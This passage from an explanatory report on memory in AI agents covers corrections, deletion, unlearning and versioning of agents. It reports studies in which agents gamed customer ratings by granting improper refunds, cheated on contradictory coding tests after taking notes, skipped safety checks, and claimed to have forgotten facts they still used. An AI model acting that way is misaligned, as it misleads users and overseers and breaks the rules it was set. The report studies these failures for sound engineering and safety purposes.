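Mem0's score may partly reflect failures to find the right memory, but that can't explain why agents that were given every rule still broke 45% of the preferences. Giving them only the relevant rules didn't help, so irrelevant text was probably not the main problem. Some agents repeated the correction in their plan and then failed to carry it out. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues drew the tasks from cases where an agent had already broken a correction, so the tasks are probably harder than average.

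The TellOnce system turns each correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. Where possible, it also prepares a check that runs while the agent works and can block an action or ask for a revision. To test the check, a language model writes examples in which the rule is followed, broken or does not apply. In a second call, a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

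In tests with simulated users on one set of office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 93% of preferences with Mem0 and 39% with TellOnce, and it completed the tasks about equally well with both. The shop could use such a check to stop any refund after day 14, even if the agent had forgotten the new policy or was following the old procedure.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied claims that agents had saved after agreeing with a user. Later failures fell more when the user had the agent edit its notes than when the user retracted the claim in conversation. But two rounds of editing reduced failures only from 35% to 30% in one agent and from 37% to 31% in another, and about three-quarters of the claims remained in the notes.

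### When self-improvement makes an agent less safe

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads an agent into unintended or harmful behavior, which can happen without an attacker. Lam and colleagues use a narrower term, "procedural drift", for an agent that reinforces a poor way of working.

The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on the same ten requests every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one scenario with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen.

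Reused tools caused problems too. In 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then received a similar task with a hidden risk, such as an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with a range of 56% to 76%. Sometimes the saved tool was insecure, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new task required. Testing the tool before saving it would not have caught the skipped checks, which accounted for 40% of all cases with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 28% for insecure tools.

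Agents were also poor at judging the safety of other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn these copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7% of the time. When explicitly told to assess safety first, it refused 69% of the time.

Even the order of steps can affect safety. Shao and colleagues improved an agent's coding workflow with an automatic method that did not take safety into account. The best workflow produced three answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36% to 6%, because the combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

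The fixes that Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. In the earlier experiment with tempting work histories, telling the agents to treat memories as references and not as rules lowered the average rate of unsafe behavior from 72% to 51%. The researchers also recommend, but did not test, scanning each new tool for weaknesses and having a model judge its safety again before every use.

### Testing and maintaining a library of procedures

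The simplest way to keep the refund window current is to have the procedure look it up each time it runs instead of storing the number. The manager then has to change only one record. This works for values the shop controls, but the procedure will still depend on outside services and on being used in the right situation.

Skill-Pro, a system by Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, requires each skill to state when to start, what to do and when to stop. A refund skill might start when a customer asks for money back on a delivered order, and stop when the payment service confirms the payment. Before the system accepts a revised skill, it goes through recorded runs and calculates a ratio for each action:

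ρ = π(a | s, ω′) / π(a | s, ω)

Here π is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, ω is the old skill and ω′ is the revised one. A ratio of 2 means the revision makes the action twice as likely. The system favors revisions that make successful past actions more likely, and limits how far behavior can change in one step. It also scores skills in use and removes those that do badly. Mi and colleagues found that the check was essential to good results. But the check relies on old runs, so a skill could still pass after the payment service had changed.

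Before a procedure is saved, it should also be tested on tasks other than those it was learned from. Belikova and colleagues compared systems that revise skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations. After learning from a narrow set of runs, EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lost 2.7 on new ones, while Memp gained 13.9 points on the old tasks and 2.5 on the new ones. More varied runs can help a great deal, but not with every method. With them, Hermes gained 18.0 points on new tasks, while Memp gained 7.3 on the old tasks and nothing on the new ones.

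*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) maintains the whole skill library. It describes each skill by the conditions it needs, the operation it performs, the output it produces, a test of that output, and its known ways of failing. It uses these descriptions and the agent's logs to merge duplicates, repair skills that fail, retire those that are rarely useful, add missing tests, and insert converters where one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input. For example, a converter could change dollars to cents, provided someone had recorded which unit each skill uses.

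On simulated household tasks, an agent built around SkillOps succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. Without library maintenance, it still reached 71.9%. When Song and colleagues gave the cleaned library to seven other agents, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how the SkillOps agent selects and combines skills. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, and the larger libraries contained defects that the researchers had added, so the results are weak evidence about libraries that have aged in real use.

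Retiring skills by usage has the same weakness as letting unused records decay, because a rarely needed skill may still be correct. SkillOps measures a skill's usefulness by the share of recent tasks that used it successfully. A procedure that wrongly pays every customer on day 20 could score well, because the payments go through and the customers don't complain. The shop would need to list the rarely used procedures that must not expire and check a sample of "successful" refunds against its current policy.

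### Whether stronger models notice a bad procedure

A more capable model might recognize a bad procedure and set it aside. Some of the closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who used 348 coding tasks from ImpossibleBench in which the tests contradict the written requirements, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. After the models took notes on ten legitimate test repairs, their cheating rates rose by 4, 16, 19 and 45 points respectively, with Opus 4.8 going from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, rose only from 18% to 19%.

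Within the Sonnet and Opus families, the newer model was more easily misled, while Fable 5, the strongest model overall, barely changed. Each model used its own notes, so Fable 5 may have ignored a careless rule or written a more careful one. A clearer test would give every model the same faulty procedure. In another experiment, however, Fable 5 was misled. After taking notes on users who had suffered because of uncritical feedback, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

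The TellOnce results are mixed too. With no memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on planning trips and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 58. With a memory system called PGMem, Sol broke fewer preferences than Luna on the trip-planning tasks (16% against 37%) but more on the office-style tasks (82% against 74%).

A stronger model also needs access to the evidence. If the shop's refund procedure is a written checklist, the model can detect that it gives 30 days while the manager's line gives 14. If the procedure is a saved program that the agent runs by name, the number may never appear in the model's input. And if the payment service has started counting in cents, even a careful reading of the program won't reveal the error. The agent would have to check the service's current documentation or make a small test payment.

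## What it takes for an agent to forget something

When the shop shortens its return window, the agent needs to replace the old figure with a new one. But the customer who asks the shop to delete her address expects the agent to remove the address and everything derived from it, without replacing them. "Forgetting" can refer to five different results, and an agent can achieve some of them while her address remains easy to recover.

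| Kind of forgetting | What happens to the address | What an observer could test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower retrieval priority | It stays in memory but ranks lower in searches | List the stored records, or search for the exact street name |
| Refusal to mention | It stays in memory, and the agent declines to give it | Open a new session and ask for something that requires it, such as a delivery estimate |
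| Deletion of a record | The customer record disappears, but copies may remain | Look for the record in the database, its files and its backups |
| Deletion with all derived records | Notes, summaries and index entries made from it disappear too | Compare the agent with an identical one that never received the address |
| Removal from the weights | The model behaves as if its training data had never included the address | Compare the model with one retrained without the address |

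Ding and colleagues describe deletion in current agents as changing what is retrieved rather than erasing the record. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) gives ScrapMem and Kumiho as examples of systems designed to work this way. ScrapMem lowers the resolution of older pages in a digital scrapbook, and Kumiho keeps every revision but leaves outdated ones out of ordinary searches. If a record only ranks low, the next search may return it once the shop deletes the newer records above it.

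An agent's statement that it has forgotten something is poor evidence that it has. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget the fact, which reappeared in the next exchange. She also removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's list of saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain the fact. But Copilot later referred to it because the chat history still contained it. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often agents fail to forget.

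### Where an ordinary delete command stops

Suppose the customer typed her address in the chat about the lost parcel, and the shop now deletes her customer record. Copies could remain in many places:

- The chat log holds her message and the agent's reply, which repeats the address.
- The agent's note about the parcel gives the street, and a weekly summary of lost parcels may give it too.
- The search index holds a list of numbers computed from each text. Much of the text can be recovered from these numbers, and some indexes only mark a deleted entry as inactive.
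- Cached text includes saved conversations and stored replies from the courier's website.
- A saved procedure for replacing lost parcels may use her address as its example.
- The database file may keep the deleted text until new data overwrites it, and last night's backup has a full copy.
- The developer may have trained an adapter on the conversation.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much information survives in external memory after deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write summaries and facts from them. The model copied the exact secret into at least one summary or fact in 60 cases. The researchers then deleted the original messages and acted as an attacker with every file and the system's current encryption keys. They recovered the secret, or at least its topic, in 70 of the 71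 cases. When they had encrypted each message with its own key and destroyed that key, they still succeeded in 67 cases, entirely because of the model's summaries and facts. They also found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a separate history table.

An agent can reveal deleted information even without an attacker. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) deleted a message containing a secret code but left a summary that repeated the code word for word. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the code in 68% of cases, while a matched agent that had never received the code never gave it. The researchers built the summaries to contain the code, so this figure measures how readily a model repeats what remains, not how often real summaries keep such details.

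Searching memory for the full address is not enough either, because one note might give the street and another the house number. In another experiment in the same paper, no record contained the whole code, but separate records held its three parts, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases.

Information can also remain available after its source is gone if a later message uses it. Ohrimenko gave a small model only the five most recent messages at each step. A user's remark about living in Paris was soon no longer among them, but the model could still infer the user's location from an earlier reply that had used the remark.

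### Deleting a record and everything made from it

Deletion propagation removes a record's derived copies along with the record itself. Ohrimenko defines which messages have to go:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every message m′ that the model wrote with m in its context

The deletion is complete when the history contains nothing from Dep(m) and still contains everything else. A reply written with m in its context must be removed even if the model ignored m, because nobody can be sure that the model did. DeLLM therefore puts only the most relevant earlier messages in each context, because deleting a message that appeared in every context would also delete everything that came after it.

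Ameur and colleagues apply the same rule through encryption. Their system, Linera, computes the key for each derived record d from the keys of the records the model saw when writing it:

k(d) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₙ), F(S, d))

Here p₁ to pₙ are those earlier records, F(S, d) is a secret value specific to d, and H is a function that an attacker can't reverse. To forget a source, the system changes the master secret S so that nobody can compute the source's key again. This makes the source and every record derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody has located. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

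Deleting every record that depends on a deleted message makes the agent forget too much. If each message has a probability p of deletion and a record depends on f messages, the record's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)ᶠ. When p is 1%, a summary of 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, while a note based on four has a 96% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of derived records when the model summarized whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. A shop that summarizes each customer's conversations separately would therefore lose much less after a deletion request.

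Rebuilding the lost records from the surviving messages also helps. With whole-session summaries, the question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 after the 1% deletion, and rebuilding raised it to 27.9. A narrower rule, linking each record only to the three most similar items in the model's context, erased less but still left the topics of 13 secrets exposed.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, make repair part of the deletion itself. Their scheme relies on a derivation graph, which records what the agent used to make each item:

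1. The software follows the graph from the deleted record to everything derived from it.
2. It withdraws all these items at once, so the agent can't use them during the repair.
3. It looks for ways to build replacements from the remaining sources, by repeating a calculation, rewriting a summary or procedure, or changing a small trained adapter.
4. It selects the replacements that are worth their cost.
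5. It builds and checks each one, and republishes it only if it passes and any repaired items it relies on have passed too.

In the shop, the parcel note and the weekly summary would disappear immediately. The software could rewrite the summary from the other tickets, but the note has no other source and would stay out of use.

The selection step maximizes Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ. For each item i, xᵢ is 1 if the software repairs it and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of repairing it, and λ sets the weight given to cost. If an item needs another item, the software can't select the first without the second.

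MEMOREPAIR was tested on records of agents using tools and carrying out long tasks. After a source was deleted, corrected or outdated, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. MEMOREPAIR left none, but this follows from its design, because it withdraws everything in the graph and the tests supplied a complete graph. The repair results are more informative. After deletions, MEMOREPAIR republished 22% of the potentially repairable items in the tool-use records and 5% in the long-task records. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 25% and 5.5%, and MEMOREPAIR did about 60% of the work that would have taken.

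Forgetting derived items depends on having recorded how they were derived. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a whole chain of later records. *MemTX* also follows a derivation graph and likewise does not repair unrecorded derivations.

Corrections may need less tracking than deletions. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo et al., 2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant and found that only about a quarter of the records derived from a corrected fact needed repair. A conclusion can still hold if other evidence supports it, like the shop's note about broken kettles. The researchers had a language model record only the links that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following those links reached only half of the derived records but at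 least 95% of the wrong ones.

That shortcut is unsafe for deletion, because a record can contain the customer's address even if its conclusion doesn't depend on it. The shop could use the narrower graph to correct its return window but would need the complete one to erase an address.

### Removing knowledge from the weights

Deleting records doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. Exact unlearning means retraining without the unwanted data. If the address appeared only in the shop's support conversations, the developer can return to the supplier's original weights and repeat the fine-tuning without the chat that contained it. If the address was also in the supplier's training data, only the supplier can retrain the model, at a much higher cost.

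Approximate unlearning trains the existing model further so that it no longer produces the unwanted material. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted examples. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also increases this error, but limits the change by comparing the model with its earlier version. Many methods also train on examples of what the model should retain.

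The usual goal is for the unlearned model to behave like a retrained one. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the difference between the two:

d = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

Here, d is the average squared difference between the predictions of the unlearned model, θᵤ, and those of the retrained model, θᵣ, on m test inputs. Unlearning succeeds if d is below a chosen tolerance.

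Zhao and colleagues compared retraining with approximate methods on an adapter trained to use tools. Retraining suppressed 92% of the unwanted material, and the fastest approximate method suppressed 86% in about an eighth of the computing time. Their experiment also shows why an agent may need changes to both its weights and its records. When they changed only the weights, 83% of the agent's later actions still used invalid information from its records. When they repaired only the records, the adapter suppressed 12.5% of the unwanted material, up from 8.7%. Doing both reduced the use of invalid information to zero and raised suppression to 86%.

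### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

Further training can restore what a model seemed to have forgotten, even if the new data doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 2 7B trained on facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then trained it on harmless questions. The form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. Questions asking for the full names of other authors brought back the forgotten names. Questions about the birthplaces and jobs of the forgotten authors had less effect, even though they contained the names.

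This is a problem for a shop that keeps training its model on support chats, because other customers give their addresses in similar words. Yoon and colleagues reduced the effect by rewriting the unwanted examples in many forms before unlearning them. This also made unlearning faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

A harsher test trains the model on the forgotten material again. Any model can learn from that material, so the useful comparison is with a model retrained without it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned through gradient ascent or NPO recovered the material quickly, while a retrained model was more resistant. The approximate methods had therefore probably left traces of the material in the model. The newer method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 in one combined test of forgetting and retained ability, but it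 too became less effective after one pass of such training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that further training easily undoes existing unlearning methods because they mostly change the strongest directions in the model's internal representations. A method that changed weaker directions was more resistant to relearning.

Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often store each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, which rounds the weight to one of a few allowed values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the gap between neighboring values as:

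s = max|W| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here max|W| is the size of the largest weight and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 1, the gap is 0.125 with 4 bits and about 0.008 with 8. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. With 4 bits, both numbers round to 0.25 and the change disappears, but with 8 bits they round to different values.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that unlearning typically changed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B by 47 to 828 times less than the gap between adjacent values in a common 4-bit compression format. Models that had unlearned hazardous biology through gradient-based methods regained a few percentage points of accuracy on it after compression. The effects of other methods survived compression, but mostly because those methods had removed little. They lowered accuracy on the unwanted questions by an average of only 1.6 points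 across a large set of experiments.

Applying those milder methods more strongly to Llama also damaged its other knowledge. Accuracy on the unwanted questions fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell to between 20% and 30%. The researchers' own method, MANSU, changes only the parts of the model that seem to produce the unwanted answers, and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. It kept MMLU accuracy within three points of the original, and accuracy on the unwanted questions fell by another four points after compression.

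Other recent methods have also survived compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that knowledge did not consistently return at 4 or 8 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the unlearned model's score on one measure of remembered news and book text rose by nine points after 4-bit compression, to 29, but a model retrained without the text and also compressed scored 35. On another measure, the unlearned model scored 0.9 and the retrained one 14. Scoring so far below the retrained model isn't necessarily better, since it means the unlearned model doesn't behave like one that never saw the text.

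### Why the order of training matters

Two models that learn the same things in a different order can respond differently to the same unlearning. The single-row matrix used earlier to explain knowledge editing shows this. Fact A sets the output for key (1,0) to 1, and fact B sets the output for key (1,1) to 3. The developer then tries to remove A by gradient ascent.

| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
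| Weights after training | (2, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| Output for A's key | 2 | 1 |
| Error on A | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of gradient ascent on A | The first weight rises above 2 | Nothing changes |
| Weights if trained on B alone | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Gradient ascent pushes the output further from the value in the unwanted example, but this doesn't bring the model closer to the retrained one, whether it learned A first or last. If it learned A first, the first weight moves away from 1.5, its value after retraining. If it learned A last, it fits A exactly, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

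Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with more weights than they need. If two models trained in different orders start out with a difference Δ₀ in their weights, then after t steps of gradient ascent the difference is:

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

The matrix M depends on the step size and the examples to be forgotten, and I is the identity matrix. The models' predictions eventually diverge exponentially, so the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

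Similar effects appeared in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four stages of training, with safety training in a different position each time, and then unlearned the safety training. Safety training was usually hardest to remove when it had come last. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when safety training had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. For some models, the order of training changed the effect of identical unlearning on mathematics scores by more than 20 points.

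The training order also affected how deeply a model forgot. The researchers taught a smaller Llama model two wordings of the same unsafe answers, then made it unlearn one of them. In four of six training orders, the model remained likely to produce the other wording. A tester at the shop could therefore find that the model no longer recites an address in its original form, but miss that it still gives the address in another form.

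These results apply to methods that use only the unwanted examples and ignore the training history. They don't rule out methods that also use the data to be kept, or training designed from the start to allow removal. But they mean a developer can't assume that an unlearning method that works on last week's data will work equally well on last year's.

### When forgetting brings back an old fault

Yu and colleagues removed data that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. They chose this data to study unlearning, and they acknowledge that removing it amounts to breaking a model's safety training. A developer could accidentally do something similar if she has to delete a conversation that also contains a correction.

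Suppose after the lost parcel, the shop's agent saved a warning to confirm a customer's address before sending a replacement. The warning came from the conversation the customer now wants the shop to delete. Strict deletion removes the warning too, and the agent may go back to sending parcels to old addresses. A manager could prevent this by writing the general rule herself, without the customer's details, before the deletion.

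Deleting a correction can also put an old record back into use. If the shop erases a former employee's messages, it may lose its only note of the new 14-day return window, leaving nothing to contradict the old summary that lists 30 days. In the supply-chain simulation by Chae and colleagues, outdated conclusions of this kind lowered accuracy on later questions from 99.6% to 90.7%, even though the assistant had the corrected source. Before deleting a record, the software should check whether that record replaced an older one and, if so, retire the older one too.

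The repair experiments suggest that such losses could be common, because most derived records didn't return after a deletion. But the experiments measured lost records and wrong answers, not lost warnings. A developer can keep a test for each serious fault she has fixed and run the tests after every large deletion.

### What a test of forgetting can establish

If any attempt recovers the secret, deletion has failed, so a single unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove that deletion worked. Saleh and colleagues rule out lucky guesses by comparing each agent with one that never received the secret. In their tests, almost all successful recoveries came from the first question, so even a short test is worthwhile.

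However, scoring can miss a leak. With the original answer format, their scoring program recorded no recoveries from the models Mistral and Phi-3. Yet in one set of 104 tests, the complete secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's replies and 78 of Phi-3's, in a part of the reply the program didn't read. Partial leaks are also easy to miss. When one part of a code was gone, no model gave the whole code, but most still gave the other parts. A tester should search the full reply for any part of the address.

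A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only under its assumptions. Linera's guarantee requires sound encryption and a complete record of what the model saw. It doesn't cover the model's weights, another message in which the customer repeated her address, or a copy that had already left the system, such as a label sent to the courier. A permanent log that proves the deletion may also contain the address.

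Knowledge stored in a model's weights has no separate record that someone could look up to confirm deletion. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking whether the model still gives the unwanted answer, whether related knowledge survives, and whether both results last. It also recommends trying to extract training text and using membership inference, which tries to tell whether an item was in the training data. But it notes that membership inference often does little better than guessing on models with standard training, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the item.

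Looking inside the model can help distinguish erasure from refusal. Sadhu and colleagues trace which parts of a model produce an answer before and after unlearning, and measure how much each part's contribution changes. Little change suggests the knowledge is still there and the model has only stopped expressing it. A large change is harder to interpret, because general damage to the model can also cause it.

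Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one is a stronger test, but it requires the retraining that approximate unlearning was supposed to avoid. Once the shop has a retrained model, it can deploy that model instead. The best evidence that the retrained model doesn't contain the address is its training history, which lists the data used at each stage, starting from weights whose supplier can show that the address was never in the training data.

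## Version control and the release of changes

A training history shows what a model learned from and lets a developer return to an earlier stage. Software teams already save each version of their code, note who changed what, and go back when a new version fails. An agent is harder to manage this way because its behavior depends on more than code. A version of an agent consists of its weights, memory, stored procedures, instructions, tools and settings at one moment. The settings include how long the model reasons before it answers and limits such as the largest refund the agent may pay.

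Restoring only one part can create a version that nobody has tested. Suppose the shop's payment service offers an old interface that counts in dollars and a new one that counts in cents. Version 11 of the agent uses the old interface. For version 12, the developer switches to the new one, rewrites the refund procedure to match, and changes the return window. The new interface turns out to be slow, so she restores only the old tool settings.

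| | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 12 with the old tool settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return window in the instructions | 30 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Number the procedure sends for a $40 refund | 40 | 4000 | 4000 |
| Unit the payment tool expects | Dollars | Cents | Dollars |
| What the customer receives | $40 | $40 | $4,000 |

Versions 11 and 12 both passed her tests. But if each of the agent's six parts exists in two saved forms, there are 64 possible combinations, and she has tested only two of them. She could restore all of version 11, which would also bring back the 30-day window, or treat the mixture of the two versions as version 13 and test it before any customer uses it.

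### Snapshots, logs and pinned versions

A snapshot is quick to restore, but comparing two snapshots doesn't show why the return window changed. A change log lists each change in order, with its time, author and reason. Rebuilding an old state from the log alone means replaying every change up to that point, so it makes sense to keep both snapshots and a log.

Pinning a version means specifying exactly which one an application uses, so that a newer one has no effect until someone changes the number. Nowicki (2026), in *Managed Agents tutorial*, demonstrates this on Anthropic's platform with an agent that sends support tickets to one of four teams. Version 1 routed 19 of 20 test tickets correctly. Version 2 added a rule that any ticket mentioning usage or rate limits should go to the platform team. The example product charges by usage, so billing complaints mention usage too, and the number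 of billing tickets routed correctly fell from four out of five to two. To undo the change, Nowicki set the application to use version 1 again, and a rerun routed four of the five correctly. Five tickets are too few to measure accuracy well, but they were enough to show that the rule was too broad.

The platform doesn't require anyone to approve a new version. If an application gives only the agent's name, its next session uses whatever version is newest. Nowicki therefore recommends that every live application pin a version, and that changes to the pinned number go through review.

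### What agent platforms include in a version

Several large platforms now assign version numbers to whole agents, but they differ in which parts a version includes. Anthropic's *Define your agent* and Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describe two such systems, and AWS offers a third in AgentCore.

| Platform | Parts in one version | What runs by default | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model, instructions, tools, outside connections, skills | The latest version | Pin an earlier version |
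| Snowflake | Configuration, instructions, tools, skills | Usually the latest saved version | Move the "production" label to an earlier version |
| AWS | Model, instructions, tools, memory, limits, environment | The latest version | Point the application's endpoint at an earlier version |

AWS lists memory among the contents of a version, but its versions hold configuration, so this probably means the memory settings rather than the stored records. Anthropic's list does not include memory. A developer who pins an earlier version may therefore get the old instructions together with notes the agent wrote under the new ones.

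The defaults favor new versions. Microsoft's Foundry platform sends all traffic to the latest version by default. On Snowflake, requests that don't name a version go to the editable working copy until a developer saves a second version, so users see unfinished changes immediately.

Other defaults can change an agent without anyone intending it. When a developer switches an agent to a different model on Anthropic's platform and doesn't specify a reasoning effort, the effort resets to the new model's default. In contrast, an agent that delegates to another agent keeps using the version it was set up with. If the shop changed the return period in a separate returns agent from 30 days to 14, the main agent would keep delegating to the 30-day version until someone changed the reference.

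### Histories of single memories and snapshots of all of them

Platforms keep the history of memory separately. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains that Memory Bank saves an unalterable revision each time a memory changes, and that a developer can restore any revision by its ID. When a model updates a memory automatically, the revision also contains the facts the model extracted before merging them with the old text. If the shop's developer finds a false memory that late refunds are allowed, she can use these facts to check whether the model misread the conversation or distorted the fact while merging it.

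Revisions expire after 365 days by default, and developers can turn them off. After a memory is gone, its revisions remain accessible for only 48 hours. Memory Bank can automatically delete a memory that it classifies as invalidated by new information. If it wrongly deleted the 14-day rule on a Friday evening, by Monday morning the developer could no longer recover the rule from the revisions.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a similar version history, which keeps each version for 30 days and a memory's most recent versions for longer. There is no restore command, so the developer copies the old text back. The versions remain after the memory is deleted, which helps if the deletion was accidental, but if a customer wants her address erased, the developer has to redact every old version that contains it. Redaction removes the text but keeps the record of who changed the memory and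 when.

Revision histories for individual memories work best when the developer knows which memory is wrong. Suppose one misleading chat caused the agent to rewrite three notes and create a fourth. Restoring one note would leave the other errors in place. Memory Bank returns the previous revision of every memory that an automatic update changed or deleted. A developer who saved that list could restore the three rewritten notes, but would have to delete the new one separately. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead saves the entire memory at every write. Restoring the snapshot from before the chat would undo all four errors at once, but would also remove every useful note the agent had saved since.

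A branch is a separate copy that a developer can change without affecting the original. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature similarly writes a consolidated version of a memory store to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. The shop's developer could test the agent with the new store before switching to it. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original after the switch, but archiving is permanent, and new sessions can't use an archived store. She should leave the original active until she trusts the new one. She would also have to copy any notes the agent saved to the original during testing into the new store.

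### Releasing a change to a few users first

In a staged release, often called a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one. AWS recommends starting at 5–10% and moving all traffic over only if quality holds up. It also advises developers to automate the return to the old version, aim to complete it within five minutes, and practice it every quarter.

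A small release limits the damage but takes longer to reveal rare faults. If the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 50 a day. A fault that affects one request in 200 has a 22% chance of appearing on the first day and an 83% chance of appearing within a week, and someone still has to recognize it as a fault when it appears.

On Anthropic's platform, a note that one session writes to a memory store becomes available to every session that shares the store. If the old and new versions of the shop's agent share a store, a bad note from the 5% can affect the other 95%, and the note stays in the store after the developer withdraws the new version. She can avoid this by giving the new version its own branch of the memory or read-only access to the shared store.

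### The DMM-Gov proposal

*Memory in Large Language Models*, a September 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, combines many of these practices in a scheme called DMM-Gov (Dynamic Memory Management and Governance). The scheme keeps separate version histories for weights, search indexes and logs of procedural memory. It records which versions depend on each other using snapshots and fingerprints (short codes computed from the contents). The shop could use such a record to link its new refund procedure to the payment interface that counts in cents.

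Before making a change, the developer sets thresholds for lost ability and the rate of unsupported claims. The developer first releases the change to low-risk traffic and monitors the results. If either measure exceeds its threshold, or the agent gets worse at handling conflicting evidence, the software automatically refuses requests, reduces the service or reverts the change.

The table compares some of the suggested levels with the editing results described earlier, or with what they would permit in the shop.

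| Measure | Suggested level | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | About 90% | Several methods reach this on lenient tests. In a realistic test, the average after 1,000 edits was 9%. |
| Locality | About 95% | On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B scores 90 before anyone edits it. |
| Lost general ability | At most 1–2% | Models edited with REVIVE lost 14% of their GLUE performance on average. |
| Freshness (use of current facts) | At least 75–85% | The agent could miss the current return window in up to a quarter of cases. |
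| Unsupported claims | At most 5–10% | Up to one claim in ten could lack evidence. |

Zhang and colleagues drew these ranges from published research and industrial case studies. They call the ranges illustrative and advise developers to adjust them to the risk of each task. The ranges are therefore some evidence of what systems have achieved on particular tests, but they do not show that a system that meets them is safe to release. The locality threshold is meaningless without a named test, because even an unedited model would fail it on CounterFact. The freshness range may suit a general question-answering service, but it is far too lenient for refunds.

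A limit on lost ability is easier to justify, since any developer wants to know whether an update made the model worse at other things. But a loss of 1–2% is hard to measure. For a model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but a small test could still trigger a reversal by chance or miss a real loss.

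DMM-Gov also proposes a certificate for each edit or deletion, with seven parts. For the shop's new return window, it could contain:

- Target: the 14-day rule, with a link to the official policy.
- Time: the date the rule takes effect, and which earlier orders keep the old terms.
- Method: a corrected memory record and a revised refund procedure.
- Verification: the test results and the thresholds set beforehand.
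- Regression: further tests with long documents, conflicting facts and unfamiliar wording.
- Rollback: the snapshot to restore, and what else restoring it would affect.
- Audit: version numbers, the log of operations, and who approved the change.

A deletion certificate should refer to the customer's address only by a record number. Any certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and two well-documented failures show how much good tests can miss.

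### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

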